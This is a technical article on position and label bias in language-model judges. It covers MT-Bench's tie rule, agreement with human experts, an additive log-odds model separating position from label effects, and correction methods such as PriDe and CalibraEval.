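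A likely cause is the combination of asking for scores and asking for them before any explanation. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. In its test of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on 640 pairs, the model was consistent on 78% when it named a winner but on only 39% when it had to print two scores straight away. In the MT-Bench study, where the explanation apparently still came first, asking for scores raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2% to 55.0%. Neither study varied the order of explanation and scores while tracking which position GPT-3.5 favoured, so this remains a guess. The answers, the names and the place of the instructions may also have contributed.

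The form of the verdict can also change GPT-4's preference. *Split and Merge* includes a test that uses a single scale, where low numbers favour the first answer and high numbers favour the second. GPT-4 was consistent on about 93% of pairs when it named a winner, but on only 61.5% when it used this scale. More than 78% of its inconsistent verdicts on the scale were a 5, the strongest preference for the second answer.

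Later studies also show the preferred position changing with the material. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the preference on a scale from −1 (always picks the first answer) to 1 (always picks the second). GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench questions and −0.13 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. GPT-3.5's preference also reversed, but only slightly, with scores of 0.06 and −0.02. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), GPT-4 compared summaries of news articles and clearly favoured whichever came second.

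The newer GPT-4o-mini has favoured different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it judged pairs of summaries, and 273 of its 329 order-dependent results favoured the second one. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position preference once and subtract it from later results. They need to measure it again for each new prompt or kind of text, or use a method that works whichever position the judge favours.

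### The tie rule and random positions

Zheng and colleagues propose two ways to handle position bias. In the first, which they call the conservative approach, the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Any other result is a tie. In the second, the judge compares each pair once, in random order, so that neither model benefits from its position on average. They used the conservative approach in their own experiments.

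The tie rule became common practice. Li and colleagues report in their survey that developers also use it when producing preference data for training. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes routinely running every pair in both orders, following a trial on 1,120 pairs. In that trial, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. These figures count a tie in only one order as inconsistent.

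The tie rule requires a second call to the judge for every pair. It also records different results as the same verdict, a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* separates three of them: the judge picks the same position twice, declares a tie in one order only, or declares a tie in both. Only the last is a stable judgment that the answers are equally good. In the MT-Bench test, the rule would have produced ties on at least three quarters of the pairs Claude-v1 judged, and someone reading only the final verdicts might have thought Claude-v1 was a cautious judge.

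Shi and colleagues use a win rate that counts these ties as half a win:

$$W = \frac{C_w + \frac{1}{2}(C_t + C_I)}{n}$$

Here $C_w$ is the number of pairs that a model wins in both orders, $C_t$ the number of ties in both orders, $C_I$ the number of inconsistent pairs and $n$ the total.

A simple model shows how the two methods compare. Suppose the judge's verdict follows the position on a share $f$ of the pairs, and on the rest the judge picks the same answer in either order. If a chatbot wins a share $q$ of the rest, its expected win rate is

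$$E[W] = (1-f)\,q + \frac{f}{2}$$

Both methods make a real lead look smaller than it is, though neither favours the wrong chatbot. On pairs where position decides the verdict, the tie rule gives each chatbot half a win, and random order gives it a full win half the time, which averages out to the same score. If position decides a share $f = 0.35$ of pairs, as for GPT-4, and the better chatbot wins a share $q = 0.6$ of the rest, its expected win rate is 56.5%.

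Random order adds noise, because the winner of a pair is left to chance when the verdict depends on position. If this happens in a fraction $f$ of $n$ pairs, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f/4n}$. For GPT-4, that is 3.3 percentage points on 80 questions and 0.3 on 8,000, which is why Zheng and colleagues recommend random order only for large evaluations.

The tie rule doesn't always give the more precise win rate for the same number of calls, though. Judging 80 pairs twice takes as many calls as judging 160 pairs once. For two evenly matched chatbots and $f = 0.35$, the standard error of the win rate is 4.5 points with 80 double judgments and 4.0 with 160 single ones. Double judgments have the smaller error only when the judge follows the position on more than about half of the pairs. At Claude-v1's 75%, their standard error is 2.8 points, against 4.0 for single judgments. Swapping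 is also worth the extra calls if the researcher has only 80 questions or needs to know which individual verdicts to trust.

### Agreement with human experts

Zheng and colleagues then compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of their 58 human experts. They calculated agreement in two ways. One includes every vote and treats inconsistent verdicts as ties. The other includes only comparisons in which both sides picked a winner. The figures below are for the first question of each conversation, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

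| Who agrees with whom | All votes | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human expert | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two human experts | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and the human majority | 67% (821) | 85% (546) |
| A human expert and the human majority | 81% (892) | 90% (631) |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The MT-Bench study is best known for finding that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties. For GPT-4 and the experts, this removes 484 of 1,343 comparisons, including every one in which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With all comparisons included, agreement is 66%, and a case where GPT-4 picked the first answer in both orders but the expert picked a winner counts as a disagreement. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about a third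 of the removed comparisons, which is the rate expected by chance.

The 85% figure shows that when GPT-4 prefers the same answer in both orders and a person also has a preference, they usually agree. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4 gives a usable verdict. Excluding ties also raises the experts' agreement with each other, since they agreed on only about a quarter of the comparisons that their own ties removed. But the study doesn't describe showing the experts each pair again in reverse order, so only GPT-4's verdicts were filtered for consistency between orders.

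GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but a judge can get the higher figure without judging better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out and treat agreement between an individual and the human majority as the upper limit for GPT-4. GPT-4 is close to that limit when ties are excluded (85% against 90%) but well below it when all votes are included (66% against 81%).

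On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of all votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 67%. With ties excluded, the figures were 85% and 82%. The team also showed experts GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, though some may have deferred to a well-written explanation.

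### GPT-3.5 on Chatbot Arena votes

Excluding inconsistent verdicts flatters weak judges most. Zheng and colleagues showed this, perhaps without meaning to, when they ran three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Agreement with users, all votes | Agreement with users, ties excluded | Comparisons left after excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
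| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-3.5's agreement with users is 10 points below GPT-4's on all votes, but only 4 points below when ties are excluded. GPT-3.5 picked the same winner as the user about 1,300 times, compared with about 1,690 for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues explain that GPT-4 picks a winner more often and has less position bias, while the other judges also do well when they pick one. A report of agreement without ties should therefore also give the number of comparisons left.

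### Consistent but wrong in mathematics

Mathematics was one of the two most consistent subjects, at 86%, but with the default prompt GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 mathematics cases. Swapping the answers can't reveal an error that the judge makes both times, and under the tie rule such an error would count as a clear win.

GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in logic. In one question, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the assistants had to say whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Two assistants wrongly said no. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and picked the one with the clearer explanation. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it correctly said yes.

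When GPT-4 solved the problem before grading, it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was grading. It can't see those answers when it writes a reference solution in a separate call. With a reference, failures fell from 14 to 3, a large drop even for such a small test. GPT-4 failed 6 times when it solved the problem first, and the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck.

Swapping the answers also does not remove a judge's preference for longer ones, which Zheng and colleagues found by padding answers with repeated list items. Their figures on whether judges favour their own writing were inconclusive. For mathematics, at least, the remedy takes little extra computation, since the reference solution needs one extra call per question and the researcher can reuse it for every pair of models.

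## Separating the effect of position from the effect of the label

Because "Assistant A" stays in first place when the answers trade places, a flip rate measures position bias and label bias as one effect.

To separate the two, the researcher has to put the label "A" on the second answer in some of the prompts. Two answers, $x$ and $y$, can appear in two orders, and each order allows two ways of assigning the labels:

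| Prompt | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | $x$, "A" | $y$, "B" |
| Position swap | $y$, "A" | $x$, "B" |
| Label swap | $x$, "B" | $y$, "A" |
| Both swaps | $y$, "B" | $x$, "A" |

A judge that always picks the first answer will pick $x$ in the starting prompt and after the label swap. One that always picks "A" will pick $x$ in the starting prompt and after both swaps are made together. One that considers only the text will pick the same answer in all four prompts.

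### An additive model

Real judges usually have a mixture of these tendencies, and a simple model can show how they combine. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of picking $x$ divided by the probability of picking $y$. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Suppose the text, the place and the label each add a fixed amount:

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = d + s\,p + t\,l$$

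Here $d$ is the judge's preference for the text of $x$ over that of $y$. The sign $s$ is +1 when $x$ comes first and −1 when it comes second, and $t$ is +1 when $x$ is labelled "A" and −1 when it is labelled "B". The judge favours the first position when $p$ is positive and the label "A" when $l$ is positive.

Statisticians have long used models with a term for presentation order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply one to language-model judges and trace it to work by Davidson and Beaver from 1977. *BayesJudge* has a similar term. Both use a single number for order, so if each label always stays with the same position, that number is $p + l$, the effects of position and label combined.

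Here is what the model predicts for the four prompts, with $d = 0.4$, $p = 0.9$ and $l = 0.3$ as an example:

| Prompt | Log-odds of $x$ | In the example | Probability of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | $d + p + l$ | 1.6 | 83% |
| Position swap | $d - p - l$ | −0.8 | 31% |
| Label swap | $d + p - l$ | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both swaps | $d - p + l$ | −0.2 | 45% |

The average of the starting prompt and the position swap is

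$$\frac{(d+p+l)+(d-p-l)}{2} = d$$

so a position swap cancels both biases at once. Half the difference between the two is $p + l$, which is 1.2 in the example. A judge with $p = 1.2$ and no label bias would give the same two results.

A label swap on its own cancels only the label bias. The average of the starting prompt and the label-swapped prompt is $d + p$, which still contains the whole position bias. The average of the starting prompt and a prompt with both swaps applied is $d + l$. A researcher can produce this second combination by accident if the code moves each answer together with its label. The order changes, but $x$ is labelled "A" both times, so the label bias stays in the result.

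With all four prompts, each quantity has its own formula. Write $L$ for the log-odds of $x$, with the signs of $s$ and $t$ as subscripts:

$$d = \tfrac14\,(L_{++} + L_{+-} + L_{-+} + L_{--})$$

$$p = \tfrac14\,(L_{++} + L_{+-} - L_{-+} - L_{--})$$

$$l = \tfrac14\,(L_{++} + L_{-+} - L_{+-} - L_{--})$$

Any three of the prompts are enough to find the three unknowns if the model is right. The fourth provides a check, because $L_{++} + L_{--}$ should equal $L_{+-} + L_{-+}$. In the example, both sums are 0.8. They could differ for a real judge, for example because a list that starts with "B" confuses it.

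A position swap is enough for someone who only wants to know which answer the judge prefers. Separating $p$ from $l$ matters to anyone who plans to change the labels, whether to fix a bias or for some other reason. A judge with $p = 1$ and $l = -1$ looks unbiased under a position swap, because the two effects cancel in every prompt where "A" comes first. If the researcher then replaces "A" and "B" with labels that the judge has no preference between, a position bias of 1 appears.

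*BayesJudge* proves that one order alone can't separate $d$ from the bias. If $x$ always comes first against $y$, a high win rate for $x$ could mean that $x$ is better or that the judge prefers the first answer. With three or more answers, the two can be separated even if each pair is shown in only one order. Suppose $x$ comes first against $y$, $y$ first against $z$, and $z$ first against $x$. If each answer has a single score and the judge's preference is the difference between two scores, the scores cancel around the loop, and the three log-odds add up to three times the order effect. Cai and colleagues give the general condition, which any loop of three meets but some longer loops don't.

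All of this assumes that the researcher knows the log-odds. If the judge prints only a letter, the researcher learns just the sign of the log-odds and has to estimate their size by running each prompt many times or pooling the verdicts over many pairs.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

In the example, $x$ has an 83% chance of winning in the starting prompt and a 31% chance after the position swap. The mean of these probabilities is 57%. The mean of their log-odds is 0.4, which corresponds to 60%, the chance that $x$ would win with a judge that had the same taste and no bias.

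With $b = p + l$ for the combined bias, the mean probability works out as

$$\frac{P_1 + P_2}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\sinh d}{2\,(\cosh d + \cosh b)}$$

A stronger bias makes $\cosh b$ larger and pulls the result towards 50%, but never past it, because $\sinh d$ has the same sign as $d$. So under this model, averaging probabilities never gives the wrong winner, but it makes the judge's preference look weaker than it is.

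The difference causes a problem when a researcher combines comparisons among several answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the order term for fifteen judges. It is +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, where a minus sign means a preference for the second answer. Suppose $x$ leads $y$ by 1 and $y$ leads $z$ by 1, so $x$ leads $z$ by 2. With a bias as strong as DeepSeek-chat's, averaging the probabilities from the two orders turns each lead of 1 into 0.33 and the lead of 2 into 0.82. The two smaller leads now add up to 0.66 instead of 0.82, so no set of scores for the three answers can fit all three leads. For this reason Cai and colleagues estimate the scores and the order effect together instead of averaging the probabilities first.

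### What travels with the text

Swapping positions and labels does not change $d$, which includes more than quality. If $x$ is longer than $y$, it is longer in all four prompts, and its headings, tone and any phrasing the judge likes also stay the same. A $d$ of 0.4 could come entirely from quality, or 0.1 from quality and 0.3 from length, or even from a large bonus for length that outweighs worse quality.

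More comparisons don't help either. Suppose answer $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and length $v_i$, and the judge gives a bonus of $c$ per unit of length. Xu and colleagues point out that every predicted probability stays the same if one changes

$$\theta_i \to \theta_i + \delta v_i, \qquad c \to c - \delta$$

for any number $\delta$. A judge that likes length is therefore indistinguishable from an impartial one that faces better long answers. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. The order effect doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can come first in one prompt and second in the next.

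A test with biased judges showed the effect on rankings. Each set had 30 answers, and the task was to find the five that contained only true statements. Counting wins found 61% of them, as did a majority vote over both orders. Removing the part of each score that was associated with elaborate wording raised this to 85%. That correction worked because Xu and colleagues had made wording unrelated to quality. On real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, a similar correction made the results worse.

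Researchers can isolate the effect of length as they do the effect of position, by varying it directly. If the judge compares a short and a long version of the same content, any preference for the long one reflects its length rather than its quality. This is easy to do with padding but much harder with something like style, where a rewrite may also change the quality.

A source label is easier to move. If the prompt always attributes $x$ to GPT-4 and $y$ to a human, the effect of those names on the judge is part of $d$, and a position swap can't remove it. The researcher has to exchange the two source labels while keeping the texts, places and neutral labels fixed. Half the resulting change in log-odds is the source-label effect. This effect can be large. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five models compare two summaries by the same model. Describing one summary as a language model's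 work and the other as a traditional system's moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the verdict that the labels favoured.

### What the tie rule hides

At temperature 0, a judge that gives its verdict straight away picks whichever answer has the higher probability. Suppose its combined bias $b$ is positive. Answer $x$ wins when shown first if $d + b > 0$ and when shown second if $d - b > 0$, so it wins both times only if $d > b$. Similarly, $y$ wins both times only if $d < -b$. For any $d$ in between, the judge picks whichever answer is shown first, which counts as a tie under the tie rule.

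In the example, $d$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 1.2, so the result is a tie. It would also be a tie if $y$ were better by 1.1. If $x$ were better by 0.4 on every question, the two chatbots would look equally good under the tie rule, whether there were 80 questions or 8,000. The mean log-odds would favour $x$ in both cases. Real pairs differ in $d$, so $d$ will usually exceed $b$ on some of them and give $x$ a few wins. The share of pairs on which the judge follows the position, called $f$ in the previous section, is the share with $d$ between $-b$ and $b$.

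Randomness in the verdicts reveals some of the hidden preference. At temperature 1, $x$ wins both times with probability 0.83 × 0.31, or 26%, loses both times with probability 12%, and ties otherwise. If a tie counts as half a win, $x$ has an expected win rate of 57%, the same as the mean of the two probabilities. A higher temperature therefore makes individual verdicts less repeatable but can make a small, consistent preference visible in the total.

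*BayesJudge* shows that forbidding ties also hides how often a judge would have called two answers equal. If $x$ gets 60% of forced verdicts, the judge might prefer $x$ 60% of the time and $y$ 40%, or it might prefer $x$ 30% of the time and $y$ 20%, and see no difference in the other half. The model above still works when ties are allowed, because its log-odds compare only the two kinds of win.

### Alternating labels across questions

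Another method requires fewer judgments: judge each pair once and alternate the labels, so that a chatbot's answer is "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half. If its answer always comes first, this cancels the label effect $l$ on average but not the position effect $p$. Alternating the order of the answers while keeping each label in the same place cancels both on average.

Random assignment removes position bias only on average. Each verdict still has the full bias, so the method doesn't help anyone who wants to read individual verdicts or train a model on them. The assignment can also come out uneven. With 80 questions and a fair coin flip for each, a chatbot's answer will often come first 44 times and second 36 times. In the example, that would raise its expected win rate from 57.1% to 59.7%. An exact half-and-half split avoids this, as long as it doesn't line up with a pattern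 in the test set. If odd-numbered questions are easy and even-numbered ones are hard, strict alternation puts the chatbot first on all the easy ones.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested a related kind of balancing for judges that grade one answer by picking from a list of score descriptions. Each judge gave ten verdicts per item, either with the list always in the same order or with balanced orders. Verdicts from balanced orders matched human scores detectably better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never detectably worse. Agreement improved mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Balancing reliably removes the effect of order, but it may not improve agreement with people if a judge has little bias or judges quality poorly.

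### A rough estimate from the MT-Bench names

When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the MT-Bench study, Claude-v1's preference moved from the first answer to the second. We can use the additive model to estimate $p$ and $l$ roughly from their shares, but we have to assume what the new names were, because the study doesn't give them. If Zheng and colleagues exchanged "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", the default prompt measures $p + l$ and the renamed one $p - l$. If they used names that the judges had no preference between, the renamed prompt measures $p$ alone.

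The calculation below counts each consistent pair as one pick of the first position and one of the second, then takes the log-odds of picking the first. Both answers in a pair came from GPT-3.5, so differences in quality should roughly cancel.

| Judge | Default names | New names | If A and B were exchanged | If the new names were neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.48 | $p$ = 0.50, $l$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.48, $l$ = 0.03 |
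| GPT-3.5 | 1.10 | 0.71 | $p$ = 0.90, $l$ = 0.20 | $p$ = 0.71, $l$ = 0.40 |
| Claude-v1 | 1.99 | −0.37 | $p$ = 0.81, $l$ = 1.18 | $p$ = −0.37, $l$ = 2.36 |

The estimated biases are probably too small, since pooling pairs of different difficulty and counting each tie as half a pick for each answer both pull the log-odds towards 0. Still, under either assumption GPT-4 has almost no label bias, GPT-3.5 has a little and Claude-v1 has a lot. The sign of Claude-v1's position bias depends on which assumption is used, and the full four-prompt design would have shown which sign is correct.

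### The judge that answered "(B)"

*Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes a case where researchers ran all four prompts after two wrong guesses. They wanted the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to classify snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. The data set had 10,000 snippets, half of each kind. The prompt listed "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" and ended with an open bracket, so that the model's next token would be a letter.

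Llama 2 got 100% of the positive snippets right and 15% of the negative ones. It had answered "(B)" on about 92% of the whole set. The researchers thought of two explanations, a liking for positive answers and a liking for whatever came last, and changed the list to test them:

| First option | Second option | Llama 2 tended to answer |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
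| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

The four answers that Llama 2 favoured have only their letter in common. The second row rules out a general preference for "positive". The first two rows alone would suggest position bias, because Llama 2 favoured the last option in both, but it favoured the first option in the last two rows.

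Llama 2 was also less confident when "(B)" came before "(A)", which the researchers attributed to the odd look of such a list. This means that the effects of position and label don't simply add up, because the unusual order of the letters weakened Llama 2's preferences in general.

They then replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Llama 2 got 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones right, which raised its overall accuracy from about 57% to about 85%. Some bias may remain, since the model now leaned towards "negative". That option had both the letter N and second place, and the researchers didn't report swaps of the new prompt. They recommend routinely varying the order and the letters in all combinations.

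This result comes from a small model on a task with fixed options. It doesn't show that large judges also prefer "B", and Claude-v1 preferred "Assistant A".

### PriDe: estimating the preference for a letter

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, a different team from MT-Bench's, studied option letters in ordinary multiple-choice tests.

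"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" reports tests of 20 models, including gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Moving all the correct answers on MMLU to option D lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.2% to 60.9%, and moving them to C raised it to 74.2%. To find the cause, the researchers shuffled the letters in one test, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in another they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out the whole option.

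To measure bias, the study grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated accuracy for each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Shuffling the letters so that they no longer matched the options' positions barely reduced the bias, while removing them mostly eliminated it, which suggests that the letters were the main cause.

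Some of the improvement may come from the change of task, since writing out an option is different from naming a letter. Several models, such as Llama-30B, still had a pronounced bias without letters. GPT-3.5's bias on MT-Bench also changed little with the names. That doesn't contradict the finding here, because the MT-Bench judge compared two long answers and wrote an explanation first, whereas here the model had to produce a letter at once.

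Instructions did little to reduce the bias. When GPT-3.5 was told that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, its spread on MMLU rose slightly, to 6.1. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a blog post by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that telling judges to avoid position bias made them favour the second of two lettered options more.

The team's remedy, PriDe, treats the model's output as the product of a prior preference for each letter and an opinion about the content:

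$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{A}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{A}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{the answer labelled A})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for two answers this is the additive model again, with $p + l$ as the log-odds of the prior. To estimate the prior, PriDe moves the contents through all the letters, averages each letter's log-probability, and converts the averages back into probabilities. In the worked example, "A" has log-odds of 1.6 in the starting prompt and 0.8 after the position swap. The mean is 1.2, so the prior for "A" is 77%. Dividing the observed 83% and 17% by the priors of 77% and 23%, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives $x$ a probability of 60%.

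PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and uses the average for the rest. With a 5% sample, comparing two answers would take only 5% more calls, while swapping positions on every pair doubles the number.

PriDe doesn't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, as its inventors acknowledge, so its prior is valid only while "A" comes first. The method also assumes that the prior is about the same for every question. In the inventors' tests, the prior carried over fairly well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. They advise estimating it again for new material, which matters more for judges because their preferred position can change with the kind of text.

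PriDe also needs probabilities, which GPT-3.5 didn't supply, so the team approximated them by drawing 100 answers per prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that work of this kind examines only the first token, which may not match the answer the model goes on to write. The prior at the first token is of little use for a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### CalibraEval: correcting from both swaps

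Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *CalibraEval*, a correction specifically for judges. They doubted that a prior and an opinion simply multiply, so they let the data determine the shape of the correction. CalibraEval learns a curve $g$ that turns the observed probability of "A" into a corrected one. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so a higher observed probability can't produce a lower corrected one.

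It learns the curve from three of the four prompts, without knowing which answers are better. Let $s_0$ be the probability of "A" in the starting prompt, $s_1$ the probability after both swaps, and $s_2$ the probability after the position swap. (Li, Chen and colleagues call $s_1$ a swap of positions and $s_2$ a swap of letters.) The curve should make this sum, taken over all the pairs, as small as possible:

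$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2 + [g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2$$

In the position swap, "A" moves from $x$ to $y$, so its two corrected probabilities should add up to 1. After both swaps, "A" is still on $x$ but in second place, so its corrected probability should stay the same. A curve that always gave 50% would meet both conditions but be useless, so the last part of the formula rewards a difference between $s_0$ and $s_2$.

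The test used six judges and three sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The results below are for three of the judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs. Kappa here measures how well a judge's verdicts agree across the swapped prompts.

| Judge | Kappa: none, PriDe, CalibraEval | Accuracy: none, PriDe, CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21, 0.28, 0.30 | 65.8%, 66.5%, 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | 0.20, 0.28, 0.32 | 65.3%, 66.4%, 67.1% |
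| GPT-4o | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 89.3%, 89.4%, 89.5% |

Part of the rise in kappa comes from the method itself, because CalibraEval adjusts its curve to make swapped verdicts agree, and the main test used the same pairs for adjustment and evaluation. Accuracy is a fairer measure. It rose by nearly two points for GPT-3.5, or about 56 pairs, and by about six pairs for GPT-4o, which had little inconsistency to begin with. Even after correction, GPT-3.5's verdicts agreed only weakly across the prompts.

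The additive model suggests why one curve isn't enough. In the starting prompt, the log-odds of "A" contain $p + l$, and after both swaps they contain $l - p$. The curve's only input is the probability of "A", which doesn't specify where "A" stood, so the curve can't subtract the right amount in both cases. Unless $p$ is zero, only a flat curve would satisfy the two conditions exactly for every pair.

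Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted the curve with each condition alone. For GPT-3.5, kappa rose to 0.27 with either condition and to 0.32 with both. They interpreted the condition on $s_2$ as a correction for letters and the condition on $s_1$ as a correction for places. But "A" comes first in both $s_0$ and $s_2$, so comparing them mixes the two biases, and the experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-3.5's inconsistency came from the letters.

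The method needed fairly little data to fit. For GPT-3.5, a tenth of the pairs gave more than 85% of the improvement. It also worked with the labels "a" and "b", "X" and "Y", and "Alice" and "Bob". The judges had to answer immediately with a label and could not explain their choice or declare a tie, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason before they decide.

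## How much position bias varies between judges and tasks

PriDe and CalibraEval rely on a judge's preference staying about the same from one pair to the next. Shi and colleagues measured how much it varies, using 15 judges, 22 tasks, about 40 answering models and more than 150,000 judgments.

The tasks were MT-Bench's eight subjects and 14 DevBench criteria for judging software designs, such as the complexity of a class diagram. On MT-Bench, each judge compared 30 models' answers with Vicuna-13B's, a total of 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, each compared ten models' designs with human ones, a total of 1,120 pairs. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The judges included gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which are later versions than those of early 2023.

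### Stability, consistency and fairness

Repetition stability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is run several times. Researchers take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict for each prompt, then average these shares over all prompts. If a judge answers A, A, B to one prompt and A, A, A to another, its stability is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 0.83. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times. With so few runs, a judge choosing at random between A and B would still score 0.75 on average, so a stability of 0.85 is only 0.10 above chance.

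Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If the verdict stays the same for 80 of 100 pairs, position consistency is 0.80 and the flip rate is 20%.

Preference fairness shows which position benefits from the other 20. Let $r$ be the number of pairs on which the judge favours the second position, $f$ the number on which it favours the first, and $n$ the total. Shi and colleagues start from

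$$PF_{\text{raw}} = r \cdot \frac{r}{r+f} - f \cdot \frac{f}{r+f}$$

and rescale the result to run from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second). The formula is simpler than it looks. The right-hand side equals $(r^2-f^2)/(r+f)$, which is just $r-f$, so the rescaled measure is

$$PF = \frac{r-f}{n}$$

If 15 of the 20 inconsistent pairs favour the first position and 5 the second, fairness is −0.10. It would be 0 if the judge favoured each position on 10 pairs, even though order would still affect its verdicts.

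### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the fifteen

The table shows eight of the judges, plus Llama 4 Scout from a supplementary test of open models.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
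| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much more consistent when comparing answers from 30 models with Vicuna's than in the MT-Bench study, which compared two answers from the same model. Many of the 30 models were clearly better or worse than Vicuna.

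Random variation explains only part of the remaining inconsistency. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97, which implies that two runs of an identical prompt would disagree about 6% of the time, but swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts. GPT-3.5 had a stability of 0.96, which implies about 8% disagreement, but swapping changed 30% of its verdicts. GPT-4o had a stability of 1.00, and swapping still changed 24%. Separating random variation from position bias requires keeping the order fixed across repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each comparison 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts on average differed from the majority, but it randomised the order between runs, so that figure includes both effects.

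The share of unreadable verdicts matters too. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.92 on DevBench, higher than any judge in the table, but 96% of its verdicts there were unreadable.

Some judges' position bias differed greatly between the two test sets. On MT-Bench, Llama 4 Scout was nearly as consistent as GPT-4 and showed almost no preference for either position. On DevBench, it favoured the second design on about 88% of pairs, a bias that testing on MT-Bench alone would not have revealed. The option to declare a tie may explain some of the differences between the sets, but Shi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which set allowed ties.

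Adding a third answer lowered consistency. With three answers, a judge counted as consistent only if it picked the same answer in three arrangements, with each answer coming first once. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5's from 0.70 to 0.34.

### What predicted the bias

Shi and colleagues used regression to find which factors predicted a judge's consistency and fairness. They removed one factor at a time and recorded the change in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower when a regression model fits well with few variables. A large rise means the removed factor was useful.

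| Factor removed | Rise in AIC, consistency | Rise in AIC, fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1,524 | 1,462 |
| Quality gap between the answers | 667 | 230 |
| Answering model | 67 | not in the final model |
| Task | 51 | 286 |
| Length of the answers | not in the final model | 15 |

The judge mattered most, and the length of the answers hardly mattered. The small figures for the task are harder to interpret because the regression appears to give each task one fixed effect for all judges. It therefore can't represent a task that shifts judges in opposite directions, as DevBench did when Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose.

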